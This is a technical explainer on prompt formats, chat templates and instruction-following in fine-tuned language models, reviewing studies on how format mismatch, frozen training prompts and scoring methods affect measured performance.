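# Prompt format changes and instruction-following in fine-tuned language models, and when to fine-tune on domain data instead

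## What is a prompt format, and how does training bind a model to it?

A prompt format is everything in a language model's input apart from the user's particular request. It includes the markers that separate speakers, the developer's standing instructions, the fixed wording around a task and the layout. Developers fine-tune a model (train it further after its initial general training) on examples that usually share one format. If the format used later differs from the one in the fine-tuning data, the difference is called a format mismatch, and the model may follow instructions less well.

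A company whose assistant performs poorly can restore the original prompt format, rewrite the prompt, or try domain fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised or private material such as manuals and support records. Domain fine-tuning can give the model knowledge and skills that no prompt supplies, but it can also damage abilities the model already had. Comparing these remedies requires knowing what a model receives as input and what fine-tuning does with it.

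### From messages to one sequence of tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, gives a rule of thumb of three to four characters of English text per token. The Qwen vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens and three special tokens, which are reserved and which ordinary text does not produce. The special tokens mark the end of a document, the start of a speaker's turn and the end of that turn. If software fails to recognise the marker that opens a turn as special, the model receives a string of punctuation and letters instead of a single token.

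A chat program displays separate messages, but the language model behind it only continues a sequence of tokens. This is true whether or not the model's developer trained it for chat, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. (Hugging Face hosts open models and maintains a widely used library for running them.) Each message has a role. "User" labels what the person writes, "assistant" labels what the model writes, and "system" labels the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally comes first. A chat template is the rule that turns this list of messages into one token sequence, with markers for who is speaking. In practice, it is a short program that ships with the model.

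Two formats show how different the results can look. The first is ChatML, which PyTorch's *ChatMLFormat* attributes to OpenAI and which the Qwen models also use. The second comes from *Alpaca*, an early Stanford experiment in which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 52,000 instruction-following demonstrations. The Alpaca format is an instruction template, a fixed task wording that wraps around each example, and its headings need no special tokens. PyTorch's *AlpacaInstructTemplate* gives the full text. Suppose the developer's standing instruction is "Answer in one sentence" and the user asks why the sky is blue.

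| Part of the input | ChatML | Alpaca style |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Nothing | Two fixed sentences, the first being "Below is an instruction that describes a task." |
| Developer's instruction | Special token that opens a turn, the word "system", a line break, the instruction, special token that closes the turn | No place of its own, so it goes in with the question |
| User's question | Special token that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the question, special token that closes the turn | A heading, "Instruction", behind three hash signs, then the developer's instruction and the question |
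| Cue for the answer | Special token that opens a turn, the word "assistant", a line break | A heading, "Response", behind three hash signs |

A person would read the two prompts as the same request, but as token sequences they share little beyond the instruction and the question. Even within the Alpaca style, the request can be formatted in two ways, because a second version of the template has a separate input field. In that version, "Answer in one sentence" could go under the instruction heading and the question under the input heading, and the opening sentence would also be different.

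Without the cue in the last row, Hugging Face notes, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The end of the answer needs a signal too. Qwen's chat models end a reply with the special token that closes a turn, but most software for running models checks for an end-of-sequence token, so Qwen sets the two to be the same token. With the wrong setting, the software would not detect the end of the answer.

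### What fine-tuning optimises

The first stage of training, pretraining, runs over a huge body of text and yields a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce given responses to given inputs. For one example, with a prompt $x$ and a response made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity to minimise is

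$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability it gives to the next token. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99, that token adds about 0.01 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.69. Training changes the weights so that the responses in the data become more probable.

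The sum runs over the response only. This is the usual practice of masking the prompt, in which the model takes the prompt tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The documentation page *chat models*, for instance, lists settings for a Qwen chat model that exclude the user's tokens from the loss. Training runs for 4,000 steps, each on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or roughly a billion tokens at most. Pretraining uses far more data, which for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models meant trillions of tokens.

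The prompt still matters when it is masked, because every term of the sum is conditioned on $x$. Here $x$ is the whole rendered input, including its markers, system prompt and line breaks. If every training example uses ChatML, training raises the probability of good answers *given ChatML's markers*. The sum has no term for answers to the same questions in Alpaca format, so the model's behaviour in that format depends on how much of what it learned carries over. Much of it may, since pretraining already exposed the base model to many kinds of headings and dialogues, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

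The format therefore belongs to the fine-tuned model, not the base model. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that different developers made from the same base. Mistral's template encloses each user message between a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr's puts a role label in front of each message. Hugging Face says that swapping the two sets of markers makes performance drastically worse, but it reports no measurement, so the claim rests on a maintainer's experience.

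Most people who fine-tune a model start with one that has already been fine-tuned. A model with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name has been trained on a format its developer chose. In Qwen's naming scheme, "Instruct" models follow the predefined chat template, while "Base" models have not learned it. Someone who trains an Instruct model on company data in a custom format adds a second round of fine-tuning, and a prompt's format can then fail to match the one used in either round.

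Many models also go through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, each answer receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks a mathematical result or from another model that predicts human preferences. RL also uses a prompt format, because the questions must be given to the model in some form.

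LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for either sort of training. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ with 16 columns and $A$ with 16 rows, and the model computes with $W + BA$ (up to a scaling constant). LoRA therefore trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix, 0.8 per cent of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. The loss function is the same, so a LoRA model can come to depend on a format just as a fully fine-tuned one can.

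Instruction-following is doing what the prompt asks, including its constraints on form, and it is distinct from being able to solve the task. If a prompt asks why the sky is blue and adds "Answer in one sentence", a model that correctly explains Rayleigh scattering in three paragraphs has solved the task but failed to follow the instruction. IFEval, a benchmark that Google researchers released in 2023, measures instruction-following with roughly 500 prompts. They contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a particular file format. The score is the share of instructions, or of whole prompts, that the model satisfies, regardless of whether its answers are otherwise good.

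### Markup, system prompt and task wording

People say "I changed the prompt" of several quite different things, and a good deal of confusion follows from that.

A change in prompt format may be a change in markup, such as the special tokens, role labels or white space. This often happens by accident. Some copies of the Alpaca template stop at the colon after "Response", while others add a space or a line break, so the model gets different tokens. Hugging Face also warns that performance suffers when the template inserts a start-of-text marker and the tokenizer then adds a second one. These mistakes mostly affect people who run or train models themselves, because hosted services handle the formatting for their users.

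A developer can also change the content of the system prompt without intending to. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, part of the manual for the TRL training library, reproduces the template of a Qwen2 model. When the developer supplies no system message, that template silently inserts one describing the model as a helpful assistant. Qwen models from Qwen3 on have no default system message, so a developer who never wrote a system prompt still changes it by moving from the older model to a newer one.

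The rest of the prompt format is the wording and layout of the task, which users routinely vary. For example, they might write "Summarise this" instead of "Give a summary of the following", put the question above or below the document, or label answer options with letters or numbers.

Any of these changes may preserve the meaning of the input or alter it, and the two cases test different things. If "Answer in one sentence" becomes "Keep your answer to a single sentence", a good model should behave as before. The variation in a model's score across prompts with the same meaning is its prompt sensitivity, and lower is better. If the instruction becomes "Answer in French", a good model should change its behavior, and the test is whether it follows the new instruction. A model that ignored its system prompt would look stable under rewording but fail this second test. Fine-tuning on examples that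 all carry the same instruction text can push a model toward this behavior. Readers of a study that reports only stability under rewording could mistake this defect for a strength.

Changes to markup can alter meaning too. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, when instructions conflict. Moving a sentence from the developer message to the user message therefore lowers its priority, even though the wording is the same. Similarly, Qwen3's template can mark the model's reasoning as finished before its reply begins. In the example in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, the rendered input does this by ending with an empty pair of thinking markers.

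A change of prompt can therefore change a score without a format mismatch. The gpt-oss system prompt has a line that sets the reasoning level to low, medium or high. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the larger gpt-oss model scored 50.4 per cent at low and 92.5 per cent at high, without tools. Changing that one word raised the score by 42 points because OpenAI had trained the model to respond to it.

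### What developers say about their own models

Several developers have warned against departing from the format they trained their models on. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the source of the figures above, describes a custom format called harmony. Besides markers and roles, harmony has "channels" that separate the model's reasoning from its tool calls and from the answer that users see. OpenAI calls proper use of the format "critical" to getting the models' best capabilities. For example, it says that in long conversations developers should remove the reasoning from the assistant's earlier turns. In the description of its software package for harmony, OpenAI states that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without the format.

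Cohere gave a milder warning in 2024 with its Command R model. According to Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-v01-4bit*, the model card for a compressed version, supervised and preference fine-tuning had trained the model to use tools through one specific prompt template. Departing from that template "will likely reduce performance, but we encourage experimentation". The card's warning about answering from supplied documents uses "may" instead of "will likely". Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, the card for the larger sister model, uses "may" in both places, so the stronger wording has little significance. The warning is also dated, since Cohere's *Command R* now directs most users to a later model, Command A.

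None of these statements includes a figure, and a company has its own reasons to keep customers using the setup it supports. One outside source supports the statements. FinEval's *Prompt_Template*, an instruction page for a benchmark of financial knowledge, recommends the Alpaca template only for Alpaca models because the benchmark's developers found that other models scored lower with it. The page does not give the size of the drop either, and measuring it takes controlled experiments.

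## How much does a fine-tuned model lose when its prompt format changes?

Measured losses range from zero to almost the entire score, and in some tests a model does better with a format other than the one it was trained on. The experiments changed different things and scored answers differently, and some of the largest reported losses are mainly due to the scoring method. In the most direct measurement of the effect on instruction-following, a small model's IFEval score fell by nearly half when researchers removed its chat template.

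### Removing or altering the markup

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, fine-tuned a base Llama model with 3 billion parameters on Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions and responses, with every example in a chat template. They tested it both with that template and with the bare instruction. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the base model without any template and tested it on bare instructions. The table gives scores in per cent.

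| Benchmark | Base model | Trained and tested with template | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 18.0 | 30.9 | 16.5 | 31.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 39.4 | 23.9 | 43.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.1 | 48.7 | 48.8 | 51.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 25.6 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 12.8 |

Removing the template lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 14 points on IFEval and 15 on GSM8K. This erased the whole gain from fine-tuning, leaving the model at or slightly below the base model on both benchmarks. The copy trained and tested without a template did as well as or better than the one trained and tested with it, so the benefit came from using the same format in training and use, as the SFT loss function would lead one to expect. MMLU hardly changed, so a company that checked its new prompt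 only on a knowledge test would have missed the problem.

HumanEval scores, by contrast, nearly doubled when the template was removed. Yun and colleagues suggest that code prompts already have a clear structure and that extra markup only adds noise. That can't be the full explanation, because the copy trained without a template got the same bare prompts and scored just 12.8. One explanation that fits all four scores is that HumanEval rewards plain continuation of a half-written function, which base models do well. On this reading, the model gives a chat-style reply when its training and test formats match, and a mismatch pushes it back towards continuing text. That would lower its IFEval score and raise its HumanEval score.

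The study tests one training recipe on one small model, and it measures the effect of removing a template, not of using the wrong one. In the condition closest to a wrong-template test, Yun and colleagues drew the template at random from a pool. That condition scored 53.4 on IFEval, far above the matched condition, and they do not explain why in their discussion of the benchmarks. Until someone explains that result, the study supports a large effect of removing the markup, but not the general claim that any format change hurts performance.

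Even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model after RL once it is deployed, according to Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models. These mismatches arise because, during RL, Poolside's system stores the exact tokens the model wrote and feeds them back on the next turn. In deployment, the chat template instead rebuilds the conversation from a list of messages and may add or drop a space each time. Poolside now renders the conversation with the production template after every generation step in RL and checks that the text matches the stored version exactly.

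Poolside gives no figure for the loss. Its account is still more informative than a vendor's usage warning, because the company identified a mechanism in its own pipeline and built a permanent check against it.

### When the model's own template does worse

Chat models sometimes do better without the template their developers trained them on, so a format mismatch doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) tested six chat models on 200 mathematics questions each. Adding the chat template lowered every model's accuracy, by between 0.5 and 39 points. The prompt asked for only the final answer in a LaTeX box and included one worked example, "What is 1+1?". They ran this test to settle the set-up for their study of a way to skip and repeat a model's layers.

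The test left little room for a chat-style reply, because the models had 50 tokens per answer and an answer without a box counted as wrong. Without a template, the prompt ends in "Answer:", and the obvious continuation is the answer. With a chat template, the model begins a new reply, and it may well start with an explanation and run out of tokens before it gives a boxed answer.

A second, larger comparison by Westerhoff and colleagues supports this reading. Its chat version presented the worked example as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user turn and the boxed answer in an assistant turn. The table shows accuracy in per cent for both comparisons.

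| Model | 200 questions: no template | 200 questions: template, example and question together | Larger set: no template | Larger set: template, example as earlier exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0 | 20.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 33.5 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0 | 1.0 | 34.8 | 51.4 |
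| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 20.5 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 18.8 |

With the example in its own exchange, the Llama model lost 0.4 points instead of 18, and Qwen3-32B gained almost 17 points instead of losing 39. The chat version in the larger comparison also used different wording and a different grading program, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the worst losses seem to come from putting a prompt written for plain continuation into a chat template under a very short limit, which could happen to anyone who moves an old prompt into a new template.

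A foreign template also did well in *CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026), which compared Gemma 3's own chat format with the Alpaca template on the 12-billion-parameter chat model, without further fine-tuning. Across eight varied tasks, including code completion, science questions and arithmetic, the average score was 0.31 with Alpaca and 0.21 with the native format. Alpaca did at least as well on every task, and its biggest advantages were on tasks that require structured output.

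On a second set, of nineteen dialogue tasks, the two templates scored almost the same overall, with 0.34 for Alpaca and 0.35 for the native format. But under the native format, tasks that ask the model to write text lost between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tasks that ask it to classify or choose gained about as much. The metric, ROUGE-L, measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer, so a correct reply scores lower if it uses different or additional words. Extra conversational wording could explain the native format's poor results on the first set, but not the results on the second, where tasks with short fixed answers gained from that format.

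Both contrary results come from general-purpose chat models as released by their developers, who train them on a wide range of tasks. The model in Yun and colleagues' main comparison was trained to follow instructions on one dataset in one template, which is closer to what a company does when it fine-tunes a model itself.

### Longer and relocated system prompts

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested how the number and placement of instructions affect whether models follow them. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models) wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. A program could check every rule: an exact closing sentence, a range for the word count, words to include or avoid. Eliav scored 4,800 responses.

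With 10 rules, the models satisfied every rule in 59 to 94 per cent of responses. With 40 rules they did so in 9 to 31 per cent, and with 80 in at most 2 per cent. Much of this decline occurs because the chances of breaking at least one rule grow with the number of rules. A model that obeys each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently, will satisfy all 10 rules in 60 per cent of responses and all 80 in fewer than 2 per cent. A longer system prompt is harder to follow in full, so a drop in compliance after lengthening one is not by itself evidence of a format mismatch.

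The position of the rules had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the model. Eliav gave each model 160 rules and measured the share it obeyed. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised this share by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for the larger Qwen model. It lowered the share by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for the smaller Qwen, and made no detectable difference for Sonnet 5. Advice about where to put instructions therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another.

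These are again models as released, and Eliav did not test a system prompt used throughout a model's fine-tuning. For that case, a finding by Poolside also raises the possibility that training has damaged obedience to system prompts in general. Without training data aimed at instruction-following, RL tended to make the models stop following constraints such as limits on which tools to use. In over half of the coding tasks, the model broke a rule in the system message and so earned no reward, however good its code was. A company whose model disobeys a new system prompt can check whether it breaks the same rules under the old one. If it does, going back to the old format won't fix the problem.

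### Wording and layout

As Eliav recounts, Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only superficial features of prompts, such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and found accuracy swings of up to 76 points on some models. This is the most famous figure in the field, but it is a maximum from an earlier generation of models and a poor guide to what a typical user will see today.

Eliav's own test also varied the layout, presenting the same rules in markdown, plain text, prose or a table. Switching between markdown and plain text usually changed the share of rules the models followed by about 2 percentage points or less, and never by much more than 5. No model did reliably better with markdown, and the larger Qwen model did slightly better with plain text.

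Gemini Flash was the one exception. With 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table, while every other model stayed within 2.5 points. Eliav read the failed responses and often found no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's internal check of the rules. Layout can therefore still have a large effect on a particular model, which an average across models would hide.

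The best evidence on models fine-tuned for a particular task comes from Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*. They fine-tuned several commercial models on experts' labels to judge how innovative an app update was from its release notes. They then tested the GPT models with prompts that added worked examples or told the model to reason in steps. They measured performance by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each category, then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1.

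| Prompt given to fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Nano | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| The prompt used in fine-tuning | 0.710 |
| With worked examples added | 0.650 |
| With right and wrong reasoning shown | 0.649 |
| With "Let's think step by step" added | 0.593 |
| With a written-out chain of reasoning | 0.554 |

The performance of the larger fine-tuned GPT models barely changed, and some of the new prompts improved it slightly. Nano's losses were also smaller on a second task, judging the originality of ideas in product reviews.

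The low scores in the table overstate the effect of the mismatch. Step-by-step prompts also sharply lowered Nano's score before fine-tuning, so part of the decline comes from prompts that suit this model badly anyway. Worked examples are a fairer test because they slightly improved the models that had not been fine-tuned. On that comparison, the mismatch lowered Nano's score by about 0.06, or perhaps a bit more. Even with the worst of the new prompts, fine-tuned Nano kept about two-fifths of its gain over the 0.440 it had scored with the original prompt before fine-tuning.

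### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

Most benchmarks use a program to extract the answer from the model's output. If the program can't find an answer, it usually marks the response wrong. A change in prompt format can therefore lower the score by making the model solve fewer problems (a task failure) or by making it write answers in a form the program can't read (a parse failure).

Let $P$ be the share of outputs that the program can read and $C$ the share of those that are correct. Accuracy is then $A = P \times C$, and a drop from format 1 to format 2 splits into two parts:

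$$A_1 - A_2 = (P_1 - P_2)\,C_1 + P_2\,(C_1 - C_2)$$

Part of the loss comes from unreadable answers and part from wrong ones. Westerhoff and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B, without a chat template, scored 34.8 per cent when the prompt included the "1+1" example and 0.5 per cent when it didn't. With the example, 61.4 per cent of answers had a box, and 56.7 per cent of those were correct. Without it, the figures were 1.8 and 27.8 per cent.

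- Unreadable answers: $(0.614 - 0.018) \times 0.567 = 0.338$
- Wrong answers: $0.018 \times (0.567 - 0.278) = 0.005$

Of the 34.3 points lost, 33.8 come from missing boxes. A reader who saw only the score would conclude that the model could no longer do mathematics.

The split assumes that the unreadable answers would have been correct as often as the readable ones. That is doubtful here, because even with the example in the prompt, 8 per cent of answers at the easiest level lacked a box, against 75 per cent at the hardest. Rerunning the test with a higher token limit is a more reliable check. When Westerhoff and colleagues raised the limit from 50 to 1,024 tokens, accuracy at the hardest level rose from 5.6 to 37.0 per cent. Some of that gain must come from the extra reasoning that a longer answer allows, so the short limit reduced the number of problems the model solved as well as making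 some correct answers unreadable.

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) measured both kinds of failure across four chat models and seven question-answering tasks. Each question appeared in five "wrappers" that changed only the required output format: a bare answer, a JSON object, labelled fields, labelled fields between delimiters, or reasoning followed by an answer. With 200 questions per task and five runs per prompt, the study produced 140,000 outputs. The Format Sensitivity Index is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst wrapper on a task. A companion index measures the same gap in the share of readable answers.

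| Model | Accuracy gap, in points | Readability gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

In a regression that allowed for differences between models, tasks and wrappers, each 10-point rise in the share of readable answers was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Phi-4 is an extreme example. When the prompt asked for a JSON object without markdown, 85 per cent of its outputs began with a markdown code fence, a line of backticks that sets off code. The program could read only 2.8 per cent of the answers, so accuracy could not have exceeded that figure even if every answer had been correct, and measured accuracy was 0.7 per cent.

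Mehta's set-up probably exaggerates the gaps because it cut outputs off at 24 tokens, which is hardly enough for the wrapper that asks for reasoning first. Differences in readability also don't fully explain the gaps, since some wrappers raised accuracy even where nearly all answers were already readable.

Phi-4 used markdown after the prompt told it not to, so its parse failures are failures of instruction-following, not just artefacts. If a company's software expects clean JSON, its users will see an outage. Code that strips the markdown fence, or a decoder that permits only valid JSON, can repair a parse failure in an afternoon, but neither will help a model that has stopped solving the problem.

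Some evaluations score multiple-choice questions without using generated text. They read the probability that the model gives to each answer letter at a chosen position in the sequence. This method can also give misleading scores if that position doesn't match where the template places the answer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an incompatible pairing of template and scoring position produced a spread of 56.1 points, while the three compatible configurations differed by only 2. The gap between scoring generated answers and scoring probabilities also varied by model, from 56 points for a Qwen model to 12.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 for Mistral 7B. The experiments did not isolate the reason.

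When the evaluator picks the most probable of the permitted answers, every response is readable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) includes results rescored this way, and the gap between the best and worst templates shrank in every model. Serving software can also cause false alarms. Poolside found that open-source code for reading its models' output silently dropped any text that arrived in the same chunk as a boundary marker, which made it look as if the model was misusing its special tokens.

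Scoring can hide a loss as well as inflate one. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave Qwen3.5 models reading-comprehension questions with four options and told them to choose a *wrong* one. They compared the probabilities of the four letters, so parse failures could not occur. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still chose the correct option 95.7 per cent of the time on questions it could answer correctly when asked to. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 4.2 per cent of the time.

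An ordinary accuracy test would mark every one of those answers from the small model as correct, so steady accuracy after the prompt changes is weak evidence that a model is following the new prompt.

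## Why does fine-tuning teach a model to ignore parts of its prompt?

If every training example has the same instruction, a model can learn to give the right answers without using the instruction. Nothing in the training data then preserves its ability to follow a different one. This is the best-supported explanation of why some fine-tuned models keep doing the task they were trained on when the prompt describes a new one.

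### Two models with the same loss

A frozen prompt is an instruction text that is identical in every training example. If the frozen prompt is $s_0$ and the examples are questions $x_i$ with answers $y_i$, the SFT loss $L$ depends only on the probabilities $p_\theta(y_i \mid s_0, x_i)$.

Suppose model A uses whatever instruction $s$ the prompt contains, while model B behaves as if the instruction were always $s_0$. Then

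$$p_B(y \mid s, x) = p_A(y \mid s_0, x)\ \text{ for every } s, \quad \text{so} \quad L(B) = L(A)$$

The two models differ only under instructions that never occur in the data, and the loss has no term for those.

Suppose every training prompt for a card game contains the rule "a jack counts as 10" and the model must state the jack's value. Model A copies the number from the rule, and model B has memorised 10. If both give the right answer a probability of 0.99, both have a loss of about 0.01. When the rule changes to 5, model A answers 5 and model B still answers 10.

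Mixing the rules in training gives the two models different losses. If half the examples use 10 and half use 5, a model that ignores the rule can at best give each number a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Model A's loss stays at 0.01, so training now favours it.

A third kind of model also fits the frozen data. It gives the right value when the prompt contains the exact old rule and behaves unpredictably otherwise. Training with a frozen prompt may therefore produce a model that keeps its trained behaviour when it should change, or one that loses that behaviour when it should stay.

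The outcome depends on the starting weights and how far training moves them. A chat model that already follows varied instructions starts out resembling model A. But training can easily lower the loss by making "10" more likely after any rule, and no later example corrects this side effect. Training therefore doesn't protect instruction-following, but only experiments can show whether a model actually loses it.

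### Renamed moves and revalued cards

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), Lin, Sang and colleagues ran that experiment on two games, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In one of the games, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid. The training set had 3,981 positions, each with the correct next move, and the training prompts always called the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. The test prompts renamed them as digits, letters or arbitrary symbols, such as an asterisk for up and M for right.

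In General Points, the player gets four cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. In all 10,000 training examples, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10. In the test prompts, they counted as 5 or as 7. In both games, the puzzles were otherwise as hard as before, and the prompt stated the new rule plainly.

The fine-tuned models did well with the old instructions, but with the new ones their success rate usually rose briefly during training and then collapsed to near zero. To find out why, Lin and colleagues measured validity, which is whether an answer followed the instructions, regardless of how well it played the game. A Sokoban answer was valid if it used one of the names listed in the prompt, even if the move was bad, and a General Points answer was valid if it gave the face cards their new value and formed a legal equation. Most answers were valid early in training,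 but the share then fell rapidly because the models stopped following the instructions about how to answer as they learned to play.

Low validity could also mean that the unfamiliar prompt confused the model. Lin and colleagues therefore built "fake environments", in which the prompt gave the new instructions but the grader scored answers by the old ones. A model can pass this test only by playing well and ignoring the new instructions, so a model that was confused or had lost the skill would fail. The table gives success rates in per cent.

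| Model and game | Old instructions | New instructions | New instructions, scored by the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama, General Points | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen, General Points | 61 | 23 to 25 | 1 |

In three of the four cases, the models did almost as well on the fake test as on the original task. Model B in the toy example would do the same. Unreadable output and damaged ability can't produce that result.

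The exception is Qwen on General Points, which sometimes followed the new card values and almost never used the old ones. The same model scored zero on all the renamed Sokoban moves, so general robustness doesn't explain the result, and Lin and colleagues don't identify the cause. Such cases are consistent with the frozen-prompt argument, under which the outcome depends on the starting weights and the course of training. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to predict which outcome a particular company will get.

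Lin and colleagues also tested the remedy the argument implies. For each Sokoban example, they named the moves with four random words and stated the mapping in the prompt. For General Points, they trained on several sets of card values. Success with unseen move names rose from 0 to 84–92 per cent, and success with unseen card values of 5 and 7 rose to 64–72 per cent. Scores on the fake tests fell to zero. Scores on the original Sokoban task fell by at most 7 points, and scores on the original card task rose.

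Varied prompts did not help when the face cards were worth 11, 12 or 13, numbers that no training hand contained, and success stayed at 10 per cent or lower. Training on written-out reasoning raised it to between 83 and 86 per cent, and combining the reasoning with varied prompts raised it to about 90 per cent. The varied prompts taught the model to follow a rule but not to do the arithmetic that the rule requires, which is a separate skill.

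Lin and colleagues also tried penalizing the model during training for moving away from its starting weights. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success on renamed Sokoban moves was between 48 and 67 per cent instead of zero, but its score on the original task was 77 per cent instead of 92. Keeping the model near its starting point therefore preserved some instruction-following but weakened the new skill. A second penalty, on changes to the model's output probabilities, gave less consistent results. Two of the three Sokoban rows for Qwen under that penalty match Llama's exactly, which looks like a copying error.

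This evidence comes from only two games and two fairly small models, and Lin and colleagues picked the training checkpoints that scored best on the tests they report. But an earlier paper, *ALERT* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), also found that fine-tuning could overfit models, in this case Meta's older OPT models, to the format of their training data, and that training on explanations reduced the problem. Written reasoning also helped somewhat in Sokoban, where on its own it raised Llama's success rate with renamed moves from zero to between 21 and 43 per cent.

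### Is supervised fine-tuning to blame?

Before this work, a common view was that SFT itself caused the failure. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles text and images. They trained each model on one rule and tested it on another. In General Points, face cards counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the training prompts used compass directions and the test prompts used "left" and "right". The table shows percentage scores under the unseen rule, and the navigation scores are for individual steps.

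| Task | Starting score | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| General Points, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT made the models worse under the new rule in every case, and RL made them better. The RL models had first gone through some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the format of their answers.

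Lin and colleagues reproduced the SFT collapse. But when they varied the training prompts so that the model had to follow the instructions, the same SFT loss produced models that obeyed new instructions, so the loss alone doesn't explain the collapse. With both varied prompts and written reasoning, SFT matched or beat their own RL models on almost every test.

That comparison is less favourable to SFT than it looks. The reasoning examples came from a Qwen3 model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same games, so the SFT models gained some of RL's benefits. Their RL baseline was also weak in places, with Llama reaching only 43 per cent on the original Sokoban task.

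The frozen prompt doesn't fully explain the difference between SFT and RL, because Chu's RL models also saw a single rule in training and kept following instructions. This is probably because RL trains a model on answers it already tends to produce. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting behaviour than SFT did, and their own results with a distance penalty are consistent with this explanation.

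Later comparisons further weaken the claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many studies of SFT and RL fail to separate differences in optimisation, data and model capability. Many also measure whether old abilities survive, which is a different question from whether new ones generalise. Ignoring a changed instruction is mostly a loss of an old ability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that SFT generalised as well as RL when both had the same budget of model-written solutions, and better when the SFT data also came from a careful mix of sources. That study tested the generalisation of reasoning in Qwen models, not obedience to new instructions. The evidence no longer supports a general rule that SFT memorises, but it does support a warning about SFT on one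 fixed instruction.

### Documents the model can do without

The same reasoning applies to parts of the prompt that vary. Suppose a training example supplies a document about France and asks for the country's capital. A model that can already answer the question without help can reach the same loss whether or not it uses the document. If many examples are like this, training does little to preserve the model's use of supplied text.

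*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of this in open chat models. Each model had to retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. When the prompt used the chat template, most of the eight instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions. The models made far fewer errors without the template, so they had kept the ability to retrieve the sentence.

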